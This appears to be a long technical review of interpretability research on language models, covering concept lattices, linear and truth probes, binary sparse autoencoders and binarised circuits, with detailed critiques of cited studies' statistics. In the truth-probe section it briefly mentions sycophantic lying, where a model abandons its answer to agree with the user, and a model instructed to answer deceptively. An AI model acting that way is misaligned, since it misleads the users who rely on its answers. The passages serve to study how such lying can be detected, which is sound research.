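Xiong followed this procedure for nearly 600 concepts at once, to test whether language models store the relations between concepts as well as the concepts themselves. The theory comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that begins with a table of objects and yes-or-no attributes. A formal concept consists of a set of objects and all the attributes they share, where no other object has all of these attributes. Adding an attribute never enlarges the set of objects. For example, birds have feathers and lay eggs, and adding the attribute "hunts" narrows the set to birds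 of prey. Ordered by inclusion of their object sets, the concepts form a lattice, in which any two have a largest common subconcept, called their meet, and a smallest common superconcept, called their join.

Each attribute's direction and threshold define a half-space, and a concept with several attributes is the region where their half-spaces overlap. Xiong proves that thresholded directions always produce a lattice, but so does any yes-or-no table, including one built from random directions. Evidence about language models therefore has to come from the experiments.

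Xiong took the objects from five domains of WordNet, a database of English words that records which things are kinds of other things. Xiong used GPT-4o to generate attributes such as "can fly" and to classify which objects had them, which produced about 2.7 million answers. To represent an object, Xiong averaged the final-layer hidden states of its names, such as "German shepherd" and "alsatian". The directions came from Fisher's method and the thresholds from the midpoint rule.

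The table gives the range of F1 scores across Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that the rule detects.

| Domain | Objects | Attributes | F1 for attributes | F1 for "is a kind of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82–83% | 72–77% |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82–83% | 57–71% |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 78–80% | 62–76% |
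| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 70–72% | 62–68% |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 74–75% | 61–70% |

Random directions scored 45–50% on attributes, and a baseline that used only averages scored 50–68%. The half-space model therefore captures a lot, though less for abstract things than for physical ones. Among Llama-3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, greater size mainly narrowed this gap, helping much more with events and cognition than with animals, plants and food.

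The scores are less informative about rare attributes because they are probably averages over "yes" and "no" answers. A rare attribute can therefore have a good score even when many of its detections are false. Random directions had a precision of about 50% in every domain, which suggests this averaging. If precision counted only "yes" answers, a random direction's precision would equal the share of objects with the attribute, which is unlikely to be one half in all five domains.

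To recover the "is a kind of" order, Xiong gave each concept $A$ a profile $\pi_A$, the list of its readings on all the attributes, scaled to length 1. The score for "$A$ is a kind of $B$" is

$$\frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\,\sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))}, \qquad \phi(x)=\ln(1+e^x).$$

The score is high if $A$ has the attributes that are prominent in $B$. Suppose the only attributes are having feathers and hunting, with "eagle" at (0.71, 0.71) and "bird" at (0.71, −0.71). "An eagle is a kind of bird" scores 0.67, correctly higher than "a bird is a kind of eagle" at 0.50. On WordNet, this method beat the baseline based on averages in 14 of 15 comparisons, all except plants in Mistral-7B.

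The evidence for meets and joins is weaker. Xiong builds a meet's profile from the smaller of the two concepts' readings on each attribute, and a join's from the larger. The study's own definition requires the reverse, since anything in the overlap of two concepts must have the attributes of both. The meet of "eagle" and "bird" is "eagle", but taking the smaller readings gives the profile of "bird". In a test on 200 pairs per domain, the method still ranked the correct WordNet answers higher than the baselines did. Some joins make sense, such as "predator" and "canine" for "dog" and "wolf". But the suggested meets of "horse" and "zebra" include "pony" and "stallion", which are not zebras.

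The earlier *From Tokens to Lattices* (Xiong and Staab, 2025) recovered lattices from a model's predictions instead of its hidden states. It gave fill-in-the-blank models sentences such as "an eagle is an animal that can ..." and applied a threshold to the probabilities of the answers. This approach can also find concepts that have no common name, such as birds that both swim and hunt.

### Labels from another model

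Labels from GPT-4o make a study of this size affordable, but they mean that the attribute scores measure how well a simple rule applied to one model's hidden states reproduces another model's labels. If GPT-4o wrongly labels a rare beetle as able to fly because most beetles can, and the smaller model's hidden state for the beetle resembles those of other beetles, a rule that repeats the mistake is scored as correct. Random labelling errors lower the scores instead. If one label in ten is wrong at random, even a perfect rule will agree with only 90% of them.

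Xiong does not report a human check of the labels. If about 10% of them are wrong, checking a random sample of 200 by hand would estimate the error rate to within roughly four percentage points. The order test is more independent of GPT-4o because people built the WordNet hierarchy, but the profiles still depend on GPT-4o's labels.

The labels can also come from the model under study. Bertolazzi and colleagues wanted to know what determines a model's classifications, so they sorted arguments by whether the model had classified them as valid, rather than by whether they were valid. That suits their question, but it would be a bad test of whether the model can recognise valid arguments.

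### When the probe finds a different concept

A probe can score perfectly by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe to distinguish questions requiring deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation). It was 100% accurate on the hidden states of Qwen3-14B. But each kind of question came from a different dataset, and a probe for the dataset was also 100% accurate. When the researchers subtracted everything that the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length could predict, accuracy fell to chance.

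The paper concludes that the probe had detected only the format of the task, but this experiment cannot show that. The dataset and the kind of reasoning always went together, so subtracting one also subtracted the other and would have removed a real reasoning signal too.

A better check is to vary the concept independently of the property likely to accompany it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. They were then tested on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." Probes from layers 4 to 10 got nearly all of these backwards, ranking the false statements above the true ones. A probe that only detected whether the city and the country belonged together would make the same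 mistakes. In the middle layers, probes with the same training worked on both kinds of statement.

Sometimes the model itself mixes up the two concepts. Bertolazzi and colleagues used syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion), pairing both valid and invalid forms with both plausible and implausible conclusions. Qwen2.5-32B was on average 35 percentage points more accurate when validity and plausibility agreed than when they conflicted. The directions for the two concepts had cosine similarities of roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, while the validity direction was much less similar to the directions for two control concepts. Adding the direction for validity or plausibility changed the models' verdicts on the other concept.

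Part of this similarity could come from the labels. The accuracy figures imply that about 70% of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with about 35% of those it called invalid. The difference between the two averages therefore partly reflects plausibility, even though the original dataset was balanced. But the labels cannot be the whole explanation, because when Qwen3-14B reasoned step by step before answering, its bias almost disappeared, yet across the models the directions stayed about as similar as before.

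The researchers also reduced the bias directly. They took the difference between the average hidden states for the validity task and the plausibility task, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the gap from 35 points to 7 and slightly raised overall accuracy.

### New kinds of text

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how far truth probes transfer. They compared all three methods and chose logistic regression because it worked best across domains. They trained one probe on Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states for each of five kinds of statement (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics). Each probe had an AUROC, the probability of ranking a random true statement above a random false one, of more than 0.95 on its own kind of statement, and transferred well to the other four. On sycophantic lying,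 where the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user, the probes scored only about 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, including sycophantic lying. So this model has a general truth direction, but no single kind of example was enough to find it. Ying and colleagues could also predict how well a probe would transfer from the similarity between probes. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in transfer, while a version that gave more weight to directions along which the hidden states varied a lot explained 98%.

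For sentiment, gains on one kind of text can also shrink on another. Khan and colleagues built small classifiers from a Qwen model's preference for "positive" over "negative" and readings of its hidden state along eight emotion directions. On tweets, adding the emotion readings raised accuracy over the model's preference alone by 6.3 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. When the researchers applied the same classifiers to 20,000 Amazon reviews, the gain shrank to 0.5 points for the smaller model, and accuracy fell by 0.3 points for the larger.

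The threshold needs a separate check, because AUROC depends only on the order of the readings. If every reading in the earlier sentiment example rose by 0.9 on product reviews, AUROC would not change. But the average negative review would have a reading of 1.3, above the threshold of 1.2, and the rule would classify most negative reviews as positive.

### Readable but not used

Even a probe that finds the right concept and transfers well may pick up information that the later layers ignore. To find out, an experimenter can remove the concept direction, scaled to length 1 and written $\hat d$, from the hidden state:

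$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

If the model uses the information, removing it should lower performance more than removing something irrelevant does. *Nine Emotion Centroids* reports that removing its sentiment direction lowered three models' accuracy at classifying sentiment by between 5.5 and 37.2 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points.

The measured effect of removing emotion directions depends heavily on the random control. Probes given only Khan and colleagues' eight emotion readings classified 89% of tweets correctly in the smaller Qwen model and 91% in the larger. Removing the whole space spanned by the emotion directions lowered the models' accuracy by more than 9 points, compared with less than 1 point for random spaces with the same number of dimensions. But removing the emotion spaces also changed the hidden state much more. When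 the researchers scaled the removals to change the hidden state equally, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing random ones. On film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

To match the random removals in the fairer comparison, Khan and colleagues could remove only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger, judging by the average sizes of the disturbances. Shrinking a component leaves much of its information readable, so the small extra losses do not show that the models make little use of it. Steering gave a clearer result. When Khan and colleagues moved the smaller model's hidden states for film reviews along the labelled sentiment direction by 5% of their length, the log-odds of "positive" against "negative" shifted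 by 1.19, compared with 0.22 for the most effective of 50 random directions.

Sahoo and colleagues' reasoning directions failed this kind of test. Steering along them worked no better than 5 of the 20 random directions.

A direction can also mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Of the 100 autoencoder units most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive, though this is about 20 times the overlap expected by chance. Removing units in both groups reversed 13–27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing units found only in the probe group reversed 6%, and removing random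 units reversed 1%.

Some of this difference was expected, since the researchers had selected the shared units partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose the units on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The units that mattered only to the probe still had far more effect than random ones, so they were not unused. The reversals did not make the model more truthful. In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way.

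Ying and colleagues also found that a direction can be good for reading a concept but not for steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones. Steering with the general direction slightly reduced that preference, even though this direction read truth well across every domain.

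## Learn binary concepts without labels

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders need no labels, but their units are harder to interpret because they activate at varying strengths. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a unit in the small open model SmolLM2-135M that responds to documentation inside Python code at high strengths, but to many other kinds of text at low strengths, so calling it a "Python documentation" unit would be only partly right. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues more generally that a full explanation of a unit must also explain how strongly it responds, or show that the strength doesn't matter.

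Restricting every unit to 0 or 1 removes the low strengths. But the strengths also carried information about the hidden state, so a binary autoencoder must either lose that information or encode it in other units.

### Two forerunners

Independent component analysis is an older method, first used to separate sounds in audio recordings. If several microphones record several people talking, each recording is a different mixture of the voices. A mixture of independent signals tends to look more like a bell curve than the signals themselves. After rescaling the data so that they vary equally in all directions, the method therefore searches for the directions along which they look least like a bell curve. This suits on/off concepts because their readings cluster around two values instead of forming a bell curve.

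In *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, Musil and Mareček (2024) applied this to Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They sampled about 94 million words of text from the model and kept 250,000 distinct words. They put each word into the prompt "The meaning of the word ..." and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They reduced these vectors to 512 or 1,024 dimensions, ran the analysis, and scaled each word's vector of readings to length 1. They then set each reading to 1 if its size exceeded a threshold and to 0 otherwise.

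GPT-4o then named the components. Of the 512 components from the larger model, more than 20 represented languages, more than 40 related to programming, and more than ten grouped words by their first or last letters. The components also combined sensibly. For example, "quartet" and "trio" belonged to both a component for musical instruments and one for numbers. These are only examples, and the study does not measure how much of the hidden state the bits preserve. The method cannot find more components than the space has dimensions, so it cannot separate all the concepts in superposition.

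Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, built the restriction into the language model itself. At chosen places in each layer, they compared the model's vector $a$ with a large stock of learned vectors, called codes. They then replaced $a$ with the sum of the $k$ codes that had the highest cosine similarity to it:

$$a \;\to\; \sum_{i\in S} c_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen codes. Each code is either in the sum or not, so it has no coefficient that could carry extra information. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model to predict text through this bottleneck.

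They first tested the method on sequences from an artificial process with 100 states. Individual codes identified the states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing the codes for one state with those for another moved the model's predictions almost entirely to the new state.

Natural language was harder. In a model with 410 million parameters, using eight codes per attention head raised the prediction loss from 2.41 to 2.74, roughly the loss of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. With 64 codes per head, the loss was 2.55. Performance was much worse when Tamkin and colleagues trained only the codes, not the model's weights. The codes therefore describe a model that has adapted to them, which may differ from the original. Binary autoencoders avoid this problem because they leave the language model unchanged.

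### Training through a step function

A binary unit needs a step function, which outputs 1 if its input $x$ is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The slope of this function is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite, so gradient descent has no useful signal for updating the weights that determine $x$.

*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) compares several ways to estimate gradients through a step function. The simplest, the straight-through estimator, uses the step function to compute the output but treats its slope as 1 when computing the gradient. Later binary autoencoders often use the slope of the logistic function instead, $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$. This slope is 0.25 at the threshold, $x = 0$, and shrinks towards zero on either side.

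Suppose a unit's direction has length 1, and a hidden state extends a distance of 1 along it. The unit's input is −0.5, so the unit is off and the squared error is 1. The slope of the error with respect to the unit's output is −2, and the logistic slope at −0.5 is about 0.235. Their product is −0.47, so a gradient step of size 1 raises the input to −0.03. A second step raises it to 0.47, which switches the unit on and removes the error. If the gradient had used the true slope of the unit's on/off output, which is zero, the input would have stayed at −0.5. Even with the logistic slope, a unit with an input of −10 would barely change, because the slope there is only about 0.00005.

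This substitute can also push a unit the wrong way. If the hidden state extends only 0.3 along the unit's direction, the unit should stay off, since the error is 0.09 when it is off and 0.49 when it is on. But the slope of the error is −0.6 while the unit is off, so training raises the input until the unit switches on. The slope is then 1.4, so training lowers the input until the unit switches off. This repeats because the gradient describes the effect of a small change in the output, but the output can only jump between 0 and 1.

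For a unit that switches on at random with probability $\sigma(x)$, Bengio and colleagues derive the exact gradient of the average loss:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial x}=\sigma(x)\big(1-\sigma(x)\big)\,(L_1-L_0)$$

Here $L_1$ is the loss with the unit on and $L_0$ is the loss with it off. In the example, $L_1-L_0$ is 0.4, so this gradient correctly pushes the unit towards off. But computing the difference directly would require testing every unit both on and off. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the straight-through estimator for such random units replaces the difference with a linear approximation.

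### Keep the strongest units

Quirke and colleagues start from an autoencoder that keeps only the $k$ largest inputs for each token and sets the others to zero. They add one operation, which replaces every positive value that remains with 1:

$$\hat h = W_d\,\mathrm{Binarise}\big[\mathrm{TopK}(W_e h + b_e)\big] + b_d$$

If four units have inputs 0.2, 3.1, 0.9 and 2.4 and $k$ is 2, the units with 3.1 and 2.4 become 1. The autoencoder then adds the directions of these two units, whereas the ordinary version would first multiply them by 3.1 and 2.4. Training uses the slope of the logistic function as the gradient for the step that sets units to 0 or 1.

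Most of the reported results are for a variant called a skip-transcoder, which takes the input to the feedforward part of a layer and predicts that part's output, instead of reconstructing the input. Its prediction is the sum of the active units' directions and a linear function of the input. The bits therefore only have to represent what the linear function misses, which is easier than describing a whole hidden state.

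Quirke and colleagues trained binary and graded versions on SmolLM2 models with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. To measure interpretability, they sampled 100 units from each of four layers and had Llama 3.1 write a description of each from 40 texts that activated it. In the detection test, Llama used the description to distinguish 50 new activating texts from 50 random ones. In the fuzzing test, it judged whether a highlighted token was one that activated the unit. Both tests give an F1 score, and always answering "yes" would score 0.67.

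On the smaller model, binary units had fuzzing scores at least as high as graded ones in every layer and for every $k$. But inserting the binary transcoders' outputs into the language model raised the prediction loss more than inserting the graded transcoders' outputs. The binary units' advantage in interpretability disappeared when the researchers weighted each unit by how often it was active, and graded units often did slightly better.

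The weighting mattered because binarisation produced more very frequent units, which tended to have low scores. In layer 9, one binary unit was active for more than half of all tokens, while no graded unit was active for more than 10%. A few units like this can change the result. Suppose 99 units are each active for 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one unit is active for half of all tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.57.

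The results for the larger model, which appear only in an appendix, are more favourable:

| Test on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, plain average | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, plain average | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Here binary units did better even after weighting. This result comes from a single training run that used a different optimiser from most runs on the smaller model, so model size may not explain the difference. The result still conflicts with the paper's general conclusion that weighting cancels the gain.

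Quirke and colleagues also used sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier recognises known concepts from only a few units. The table shows the scores for the smaller model, averaged over three runs. The "grouped" version divides the units into $k$ groups and switches on the strongest unit in each. Fine-tuning means further training to preserve the language model's predictions.

| Layer | Graded | Binary | Binary, grouped | Graded, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
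|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

According to the paper's text, binary units did worse than graded ones before fine-tuning, but the table shows this only for layer 0. In the other three layers, binary units scored higher, although each difference is less than two standard errors. In layer 18, for example, the difference is 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.3. After fine-tuning, the binary units' lead in those three layers is clearer.

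A unit's description can get a high interpretability score and still be inaccurate. One binary unit got perfect scores with a description based on the verb "search" and its variants, yet some texts containing "search" didn't activate it. The test didn't detect this because it compared activating texts with random ones, which rarely mention searching. A better test would include texts that match the description but don't activate the unit.

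Interpretable units were not generally more important to the model either. Quirke and colleagues grouped the units of one layer by fuzzing score, with about the same total activity in each group, and removed one group at a time. Almost every group had a similar effect on the prediction loss, except for two groups with very high scores, which had a noticeably larger effect.

The researchers do not recommend binary autoencoders for most purposes. They suspect that some mixing of unrelated meanings is unavoidable, and that when weak activations can no longer carry the mixture, it moves to units that activate often. They also suggest combining binary and graded units in one autoencoder, since only some concepts come in degrees.

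### Two bits for one strength

A simple example shows how accurate training can create a unit with no clear meaning. Suppose texts contain praise of four strengths, from 0 to 3. A graded autoencoder can represent them with one unit. A binary autoencoder can do it exactly with two units that share a direction, if one adds a vector of length 2 and the other a vector of length 1:

| Strength of praise | Example | Unit worth 2 | Unit worth 1 |
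|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "This is a film" | off | off |
| 1 | "This film is decent" | off | on |
| 2 | "This film is very good" | on | off |
| 3 | "This film is a masterpiece" | on | on |

The unit worth 2 detects strong praise. The unit worth 1 is on for "decent" and "a masterpiece" but off for "very good". No natural description fits it, although the autoencoder can't distinguish the four strengths without it. If the strengths are equally common, this unit is also on half the time.

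The units would be more meaningful if they stood for "at least mild praise", "at least strong praise" and "the highest praise", or if each strength above zero had its own unit. But both of these codes need three units instead of two, and the gap grows quickly. Ten units can represent 1,024 strengths if each is worth twice the one before, but only 11 with either of these codes.

If there are plenty of units to spare, a limit on the number of active units may lead training to the more meaningful code. That code has one unit per strength, so at most one unit is on at a time, whereas the two-unit code sometimes needs both. The example fits Quirke and colleagues' suspicion about frequent units, but they do not show that the units in SmolLM2 work this way.

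### Penalise entropy across a batch

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, do not limit the number of active units. They apply a step function to every unit and add the directions of those that are on:

$$b = \mathrm{step}(hW_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \hat h = bW_{\mathrm{out}} + c$$

Here $b$ is the list of bits and $c$ is an offset. To keep the code sparse, the method processes 512 hidden states at a time and penalises the entropy of each bit, which measures how unpredictable it is, and the covariance between bits, which measures how much pairs of them vary together.

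If a unit is on in a share $p$ of the batch, its entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A unit that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and a unit that never changes has an entropy of 0. The formula printed in the paper has only the first term, $-p\log_2 p$, which would give 0.5 bits for a unit that is on half the time. This is probably a misprint, because the paper's estimates match the correct values in a test on data with known entropy. The printed formula would give half those values for units that match the concepts in the data.

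The penalty discourages units that are on about half the time, but not units that are almost always on. A unit that is on for 99% of tokens has the same entropy as one that is on for 1%, about 0.08 bits.

The covariance penalty should make the units more independent, so that their entropies add up to the entropy of the whole code, but it cannot guarantee this. Suppose two units behave like independent fair coin tosses, and a third is on exactly when the other two differ. No pair of units has any covariance, and the three entropies add up to 3 bits. But the first two units determine the third, so the entropy of the whole code is 2 bits.

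To test the autoencoder on data with known entropy, Cho and colleagues generated vectors in 2,048 dimensions. They chose up to 512 perpendicular directions, included each with probability one half, and summed those included. With $r$ directions, the entropy is $r$ bits. The autoencoder estimated this accurately at several sizes, and gave clearly higher estimates when the researchers removed both penalties. This shows that the method works on data built from independent binary concepts, which is the easiest case for it.

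Cho and colleagues then estimated the entropy of hidden states in Llama 3.2 1B. The estimates stayed below 700 bits, rose as the model read more text, and eventually levelled off. They interpret the plateau as a limit on how much information each layer can hold. But the estimates measure the bits an imperfect autoencoder uses, and a less accurate autoencoder may need fewer, so the plateau could partly reflect a limit of the autoencoder.

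The penalties can also favour meaningless units. If the four strengths in the praise example are equally common, the unit entropies add up to 2 bits for the two-unit code, 2.43 bits for the code with one unit per strength, and 2.62 bits for the "at least" code. The two-unit code also has no covariance, so both penalties are lowest for it.

The result changes if praise is rare. Suppose 97% of texts contain no praise and the other three strengths each occur in 1%. Using one unit for each of those three strengths gives a total entropy of 0.24 bits, compared with 0.28 bits for the two-unit code. So the entropy penalty should favor meaningful units for rare qualities, but may favor meaningless ones for qualities that nearly every text has to some degree.

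### Counting interpretable units in Llama

Cho and colleagues trained autoencoders on four layers of Llama 3.2 1B and one layer of Llama 3.2 3B. Each autoencoder had four times as many units as the hidden state has dimensions. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to describe each active unit from five example tokens, then to judge whether the description fitted each of up to eight other tokens. A unit's score was the share of "yes" answers. The table compares the binary autoencoder with a graded one that keeps the 15 strongest units.

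| Model and layer | Interpretable, binary | Interpretable, graded | Average score, binary | Average score, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 2,449 | 2,763 | 0.439 | 0.445 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 3,624 | 2,542 | 0.394 | 0.461 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 4,140 | 2,684 | 0.382 | 0.452 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 3,971 | 2,004 | 0.323 | 0.418 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 6,805 | 2,508 | 0.348 | 0.425 |

The binary autoencoder found more interpretable units than any other design in every case except layer 5, but its average scores were lower than those of this graded version. The standard for "interpretable" is very low, because a unit needs only one "yes" among its test tokens. If GPT-4.1 wrongly said "yes" 5% of the time, about a third of meaningless units would pass after eight tests. Adding up the scores of all active units avoids this cutoff, and the binary autoencoder still has the highest total everywhere except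 layer 5.

Finding more interpretable units does not necessarily mean finding more concepts. Cho and colleagues expect a continuous quality, such as colour, to split into several binary units, and they suggest this as one reason the number of units rises in later layers. An autoencoder with graded units might need only one for the same quality.

The paper attributes the lower average scores to complex features that are hard to describe. One example is a unit that responds to words containing "em", such as "trembled" and "lemme". GPT-4.1 described it as a unit for trembling and gave it a score of 0, although its spelling pattern seems real. Other low-scoring units respond to assorted function words. These units might represent something complex or be meaningless parts of a code, and the scores are not enough to tell which.

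The paper also reports that the binary autoencoder does not lose significantly more information than the other autoencoders. This is roughly true compared with the version that keeps the 15 strongest units, but the layer 14 result for a standard graded autoencoder does not support it. The standard autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 0.00003, compared with 0.04 for the binary one, although the comparison is unequal because the standard one had only a very light sparsity penalty.

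To recover lost detail, Cho and colleagues tried combining several bits into one number before rebuilding the hidden state. They interpreted this number instead of each bit, which avoids having to interpret a bit that means nothing on its own. With two bits, the number can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so it no longer represents a yes-or-no concept. In layer 11 of the 1B model, using two bits instead of one reduced the error from 0.0110 to 0.0077. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the number of interpretable units fell from 3,882 to 2,951, while the average score rose slightly, from 0.360 to 0.371.

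### Why the findings on frequent units differ

Quirke and colleagues found that binarisation produced more units that activate very frequently, while Cho and colleagues report that their method suppresses such units. The results may differ partly because the two groups define an active unit differently.

Quirke and colleagues count a binary unit as active when it equals 1. Cho and colleagues instead measure how far each unit's value is from its average, and in their interpretability test they count a unit as active for a token if its distance is among the ten largest. A unit that is on for only 1% of tokens has a distance of 0.99 when it is on, so it outranks a unit that is on for 60% of tokens, whose distance is 0.4 when on and 0.6 when off. A unit that is on for 99% of tokens counts as active mainly when it is off, because its distance is then 0.99.

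This measure can hide the kind of unit that Quirke and colleagues worry about. The smaller bit in the praise example is on half the time, so its distance is always 0.5 and it would rarely reach the top ten. Cho and colleagues partly attribute the sparser pattern in their activation plots to this measure. It may also affect the unit counts, since units in most of the graded autoencoders were ranked by raw strength. When the researchers rescaled the units of one graded autoencoder, it had more interpretable units in three of the five layers and fewer in the other two.

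The training methods could also produce a real difference. Quirke and colleagues' method selects $k$ units for every token, with no penalty for selecting the same ones each time. Cho and colleagues' method penalises units most heavily when they are on half the time. The studies also used different language models and mostly rebuilt different vectors. To find the cause, researchers would need to train both kinds of autoencoder on the same hidden states and count how often each unit equals 1.

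A more recent method, from *ISBC* (Iacus and Qi, 2026), shows how much the training penalty can matter. It learns short binary codes for text embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole documents. Iacus and Qi gave each of 127,600 news articles a 16-bit code, with a target of six bits on. One term in their loss encourages every bit to be on equally often. With this term, each bit was on for 34–40% of articles. Without it, all three training runs met the target by turning on the same six bits for every article, so every article had the same code.

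Frequent bits can still be useful. Iacus and Qi compared two groups of articles whose codes differed in only one bit. Both groups were almost entirely about sport. The words "touchdown" or "quarterback" appeared in 46% of the articles with the bit on and 2% of those with it off, while "home run" or "inning" appeared in 1% with it on and 24% with it off. But more than a third of all articles had this bit on, far more than could be about American football. Its meaning in this comparison therefore depends on the other 15 bits, and someone looking at it alone could easily miss the pattern.

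Iacus and Qi also found some benefit in training a code to be binary from the start. Their binary code reproduced 16.1% of the variation in the embeddings. A graded autoencoder with six active units reproduced 21.6%, but this fell to 14.1% when they recorded only which units were active.

All these tests used fairly small models. The largest language model that Cho and colleagues used has 3 billion parameters, and they leave larger ones to future work. The largest embedding model that Iacus and Qi used has 3.2 billion. Musil and Mareček applied their method to a model with 70 billion parameters, but they set the bits with a threshold afterwards, so this does not test whether binary autoencoders would work at that size.

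## Test whether on and off is enough

Binary autoencoders show how well bits can rebuild a hidden state, but some of the detail they lose may not matter to the model. A more direct test is to binarise the activations, the numbers that the model's parts pass to one another, by replacing each with one of two fixed values. If the model still does its task with these replacements, two values per activation are enough for that task.

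### Two values for every activation

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran this test in 2025, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they froze as much of the model as possible at its average activations, leaving a small circuit that could still do the task.

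Some of these circuits look binary. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Two binary variables are enough for this circuit, one for whether there is an opening quotation mark and one for whether it is double.

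Gao and colleagues binarised a circuit by giving each activation $x$ a low value $\ell$ and a high value $r$, then replacing $x$ with whichever was nearer.

Each activation can have its own two values, which need not be 0 and 1. The researchers introduced the replacement gradually with a parameter $t$. At $t=1$ the activation keeps its original value, at $t=0$ it takes one of the two fixed values, and in between it is a blend of the original value and an S-shaped curve. They set $t=(1-\text{progress})^5$, which falls to 0.59 after a tenth of the training and to 0.03 after half.

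They chose the starting values by trying cuts at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way from the lowest activation to the highest. The averages on either side of the cut became $\ell$ and $r$, and they kept the cut that did the least harm. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 4. A cut at one quarter gives the values 0 and 3, which still separate zero from nonzero activations but no longer distinguish 2 from 4. A cut at three quarters gives 0.5 and 4, which keeps the highest activation exact but merges the 2 with the zeros.

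The circuits often still worked after binarisation. The results were very noisy, but models with more total weights tended to lose less from binarisation when the number of nonzero weights was fixed. So did models with more nonzero weights when the total was fixed. However, extra nonzero weights also made the circuits larger, so a model that loses less from binarisation isn't necessarily easier to interpret.

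Several features of the set-up made it more likely that two values would be enough. Python's grammar is full of sharp distinctions, and every task had only two possible answers, so a single yes-or-no fact could often decide between them. The training also kept only about a quarter of the activations nonzero at each point in the model. A circuit that passes the test can do its task with two values per activation, but its activations may have varied a great deal before the test, and the same neurons may need finer gradations elsewhere. Someone would have to repeat the test on ordinary language models writing prose.

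### A channel that counts brackets

Some activations did not seem reducible to two values. One is in the circuit that closes a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another. An attention head spreads its attention evenly over the preceding text and averages a signal that is on only at opening brackets. It writes the average to a single channel, which has three distinct levels, for text outside any list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. A later head favours two brackets only when this channel's level is above a threshold.

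Two values would merge two of the three levels. They would also hide a weakness of the circuit, because someone who labelled the channel "nested or not" would have no reason to expect errors on long lists. If a text of 10 tokens contains two opening brackets, the average is 0.2. If the inner list grows until the text has 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, below the 0.1 for a flat list of 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It did, even when they tested the whole model instead of the circuit, and ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

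Other activations grew steadily along the text. Many of these were attention keys, which help determine how much attention a token gets from later positions. Keys that grow this way let the model give more attention to recent tokens.

### Logic on bits

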